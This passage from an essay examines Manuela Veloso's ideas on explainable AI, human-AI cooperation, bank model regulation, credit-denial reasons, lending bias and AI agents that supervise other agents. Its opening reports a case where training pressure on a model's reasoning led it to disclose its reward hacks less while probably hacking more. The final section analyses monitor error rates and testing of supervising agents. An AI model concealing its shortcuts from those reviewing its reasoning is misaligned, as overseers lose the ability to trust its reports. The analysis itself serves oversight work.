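Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was hacking less, when it was probably hacking more. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions. But the run with the pressure was a single small one, and even at its end the model disclosed nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Google's figures also cover only reasoning written before an answer, not explanations given afterwards, such as a reply to "why a panda?"

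The CoBots' route narratives came from templates, so they could leave things out but could not depart from the record. A language model, however, produces its reasoning the same way it produces all its other text, and training can change what it writes without changing what it does.

Here too Veloso can answer that she was setting a requirement, and Google's comparison partly supports her, since the disclosures held steady when the developers did not interfere with the reasoning. But the essay also treats the ability to question a machine as "vital for building trust", and a user cannot tell from an explanation alone whether the model's training has made that explanation unreliable. The essay's other option, a review of how the machine reached its decision, is safer if it relies on records that the model did not write, such as the web pages it opened or the commands it ran.

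### Do people and AI do better together?

Mutual need is harder to defend as a design requirement, because Veloso put it as a forecast that AI "will need" people. The HiL-Bench results seem to support that forecast only in part, because the researchers created the dependence by removing information from the tasks and giving it to a colleague the model could ask. On query tasks, the models almost always failed without the colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39% when it could ask and 91% when it had all the missing information from the start. The test shows that a person's knowledge can help an AI system a great deal, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary work depends on such help.

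Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, which fits Veloso's expectation that people will turn to AI for help with decisions. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. These losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination usually outperformed both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

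Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has become much stronger since. If the pattern still holds, people can improve the AI's result on fewer and fewer tasks, as one would expect from the AI-first plan in her 2023 lecture. But most such experiments score answers against a standard the researchers set in advance. They leave out cases like the driver who loves orchids, where the right answer depends on what a particular person wants. Her claim that AI will need people is most likely to remain true in those cases.

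## What she says about trust, regulation and AI agents in banks

At JPMorgan Chase, Veloso's interest in how people and AI depend on each other became one part of a much wider research programme. She also began to speak publicly about who should approve an AI system, how a lender can avoid bias, and how a company can keep track of its AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. These questions had hardly come up with the CoBots.

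### The research programme

Veloso told Evident that she spent her first months at the bank as a "sponge", listening to people in the business. She then set up seven research areas and divided her team among them: learning from experience; data and knowledge; machine vision and language; multi-agent systems; reasoning, optimization and planning; secure and private AI; and safe human-AI interaction. Some projects began as requests from the business, and others came from the researchers' own exploration.

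Her earlier work is easiest to recognise in the last area, where a J.P. Morgan research page lists agent symbiosis, ethics and fairness, explainability, and trusted AI. The page also gives seven goals: predict and affect economic systems, eradicate financial crime, share data safely, improve the client's experience, make employees more productive, automate compliance checks, and make AI ethical and socially useful. Its full description of the financial crime goal is "Alert before financial crime happens." The page reports no progress towards any of the goals.

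In *Artificial intelligence research in finance* (2021), Veloso, Balch and colleagues write that AI matters to the industry because of the amount and variety of its data. Banks process billions of payments and exchanges handle trillions of orders, all of which are recorded. But a large dataset can contain very few useful examples. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, a model that called every payment honest would be 99.9% accurate but catch no fraud. One remedy J.P. Morgan describes is synthetic data, artificial records in which a larger share of transactions are unusual, so that a model has more examples to learn from.

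In J.P. Morgan's published process, researchers first measure the real data. They then build a generator, which may be a statistical method or a simulation of many interacting agents, and can calibrate it against the real data. Finally, they run it and measure the output, presumably to see how closely it matches the original. A good match on those measures would not prove that the artificial frauds resemble ones nobody has recorded yet. A generator calibrated on past lending would also tend to reproduce any bias in that lending.

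### Regulation by testing

In *Optimizing AI*, an undated Global Finance interview apparently from her time at the bank, Veloso said AI needs regulation, like the many products that need approval before people can buy them. She thought this would be difficult because anyone with a computer and access to the cloud can develop an algorithm. That is less of a problem in banking, where supervisors already examine the firms.

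She then said that regulations "should be about testing and not necessarily the understanding", because the understanding follows from the testing. There is a good case for this, since regulators approve some medicines based on trials before anyone knows exactly how they work. A bank can likewise count a model's errors on cases outside its training data even if nobody can follow the model's calculations, whereas a fluent explanation of those calculations may be wrong. Her position is in tension with her 2017 demand that an AI system explain itself, but she had not given up on explanation. The abstract of her June 2021 conference talk (Veloso, 2021, *AI in Finance*) lists "algorithm explanation" among the things AI makes possible.

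US banking guidance has moved some way towards her view. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced guidance from 2011. It covers model risk, a bank's risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The guidance treats testing as a core part of building a model and says banks should also compare a model's outputs with what later happened. The agencies accept that, for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theoretical construction.

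But the agencies also write that effective use depends on "a clear understanding of a model's limitations". Testing can supply much of that understanding if someone chooses tests that would expose the limitations. The agencies rely on "effective challenge" for this, meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. Veloso's remark doesn't specify who should design the tests, although she complained that there was too little discussion of how to test.

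SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Lending is the clearest case in which a test result is not enough. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It also cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the rule as quoted in America's Credit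 Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

A model might predict defaults correctly for 95% of past borrowers, but that figure gives a rejected applicant no reason for the refusal. The CFPB commentary describes one acceptable way of finding it. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

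| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 38 | 18 |
| Age of automobile | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Income | 50 | 47 | 0 |

The lender would name length of residence and existing debts, but would not have to say that the residence was too short or explain why that matters for repayment. So the law requires much less than a full understanding of the model, but it does require information about the individual decision, which an accuracy figure doesn't provide.

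The subtraction is easy because this scorecard gives each factor its own points. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the lender has to estimate what each contributed. It could do so by changing one of the applicant's details at a time and rerunning the model, which would fit Veloso's idea that understanding comes from testing.

Changing one detail at a time can also mislead a lender about why a model refused an applicant. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has either a short residence or high debts, and an applicant has both. Changing either one alone leaves the refusal in place, so the lender would conclude that neither factor mattered, when both did. The lender would have to test combinations as well, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors.

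Veloso also told Global Finance that people review and verify "big decisions" because of regulations. She did not name the regulations or define a big decision. The commentary on credit denials doesn't require such a review, and it has separate instructions for refusals based on a score and for automatic refusals. Her statement may well describe the bank's practice, but not every applicant can count on a human review. When a person does take part, the bank must still give reasons for a denial. If an application passes the scoring stage and an employee then rejects it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed.

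### Bias, proxies and feedback

Veloso was more confident about bias. She accepted that AI systems can be unfair or mistaken, but told Global Finance that this does not happen when they have "the right data and parameters" and learn from their decisions. If "right" means whatever data and settings produce fair decisions, her claim is true by definition and does not help a lender find that data or those settings.

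Removing protected attributes such as race or national origin is not enough to prevent bias, because other data can act as proxies for them. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode carries information about race. Length of residence, one of the commentary's examples, may partly stand in for national origin, since recent immigrants have had less time to live at one address. A model that looks for patterns in past loans can pick up such links without anyone intending it to. The lender has to know or estimate each applicant's group to detect these links, so deleting the attribute altogether can make them harder to find.

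In a 2023 interview for Deloitte, which also appears as *Leveraging the power of AI in finance*, Veloso compared AI to a journey "which becomes better over time". But a lending model may not improve this way, because a lender sees repayments only from the people it lends to. Suppose the model predicts that 20% of applicants from one district will default, when the true figure is 5%, and the lender turns them all down. The lender's own repayment data will then never show that the estimate is too high, however long the model keeps learning. To correct it, the lender would have to approve some of these applicants as an experiment or find out from other lenders how they had repaid.

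CFPB's final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which took effect on 21 July 2026, removed the regulation's references to an "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its effects on a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* points out that deliberately using a proxy for a protected trait is still illegal. A model that finds such a proxy without being told to is a harder case.

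NCLC, a consumer law organisation, objects that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). For now, the regulation has moved in the opposite direction from Veloso's proposal. It still requires lenders to give reasons, which takes some understanding of the model, but it has dropped the part about outcomes, which a lender can test.

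### Agents that supervise agents

By April 2026 Veloso was worried about AI agents. She told Evident that companies now struggle to manage the data they began digitising in the 1990s, and that within a few years they may also face "a significant AI agent management problem". They may not know what all their agents are doing, or whether the agents' actions match their declared purpose. They will need ways to shut down agents that nobody uses or that keep producing wrong outputs, and reasons to trust that the rest follow company policy. She still believed in the technology. "It's not hype at all," she told Risk later that year in *Manuela Veloso on how banks can make their AI dreams reality*, most of which is open only to subscribers.

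Evident published her warning two days before SR 26-2 came out, and the new guidance does not apply to the systems she described. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should still choose suitable controls for them, but an opinion article in American Banker (2026) argues that this leaves many concerns for bankers to sort out themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of such systems. Such a request imposes no new rules, as The Financial Express (2026) notes. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that attorneys general wanted Congress to move the opposite way from the agencies.

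The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's new term for AI in general, but the framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It bases risk on what an agent is allowed to do and what would happen if it failed, not on how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

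According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable requirements but suggests that a bank keep a complete inventory of its systems, recording each one's owner, what it may do and which data it may use. That would solve much of Veloso's problem without any further AI. For example, to close an unused agent, a bank mainly needs to know that the agent exists and who is responsible for it.

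It is harder to establish whether an agent does what it declares, and for this Veloso proposed "the AI control of AI agents". She expects companies to get ahead by building agents that learn continuously from people and from their own experience, and that use what they learn to control other agents. The idea resembles her group's older goal of automatically checking compliance across all the bank's processes.

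Others seem to take the problem seriously too. Raman Jones (2026) reported in *AI won't stay in its risk category* that JP Morgan had listed AI as a separate risk factor in its annual filing to investors for the first time. Risk reported, in a headline beside its interview with Veloso, that Citi had 33 US patents for 2026 on testing, routing, watching and shutting down agents. OpenAI has published cases in which its own agents misbehaved. Only the OpenAI cases are evidence that agents go wrong. A risk factor warns investors about what might happen, and a patent doesn't establish that the invention works or that the bank uses it.

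The argument for Veloso's answer is that checking every agent's actions by hand would take too many people. A bank with 1,000 agents that each took 500 actions a day would have 500,000 actions to check. An employee who checked one a minute would get through 480 in an eight-hour day, so the bank would need more than 1,000 people to check them all. A supervising agent could look at every action and send only the doubtful ones to a person.

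How well this works depends on the supervisor's errors. Suppose that 50 of the 500,000 actions are harmful, and that the supervisor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would miss five harmful actions and send about 5,045 actions to people each day, few enough for 11 employees to review. Only 45 of those, less than 1%, would be harmful, and employees who see that many false alarms may start to approve everything. These figures are invented, but the CoBots had the same problem when they asked too many questions.

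The main objection is that the supervisor is also an agent, so somebody has to check it, and all of Veloso's questions about agents apply to it. Adding a second supervisor would only move the problem up a level, and if both run on the same underlying model, they may miss the same things. A supervisor that keeps learning may also behave differently in June than it did when it passed its tests in January, so approval before use, the model for regulation that Veloso described to Global Finance, would not be enough.

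A bank could answer much of this objection with the kind of testing she herself favors. Its staff could regularly plant harmful actions among the real ones, with nothing marking them as tests, and count how many the supervisor catches. They could also keep the logs and fixed payment limits where no agent can change them. The testers would need to be independent of the team that built the supervisor, as SR 26-2 recommends for the older models it covers. The tests would still measure only how well the supervisor catches the kinds of harm that the staff had thought to plant.
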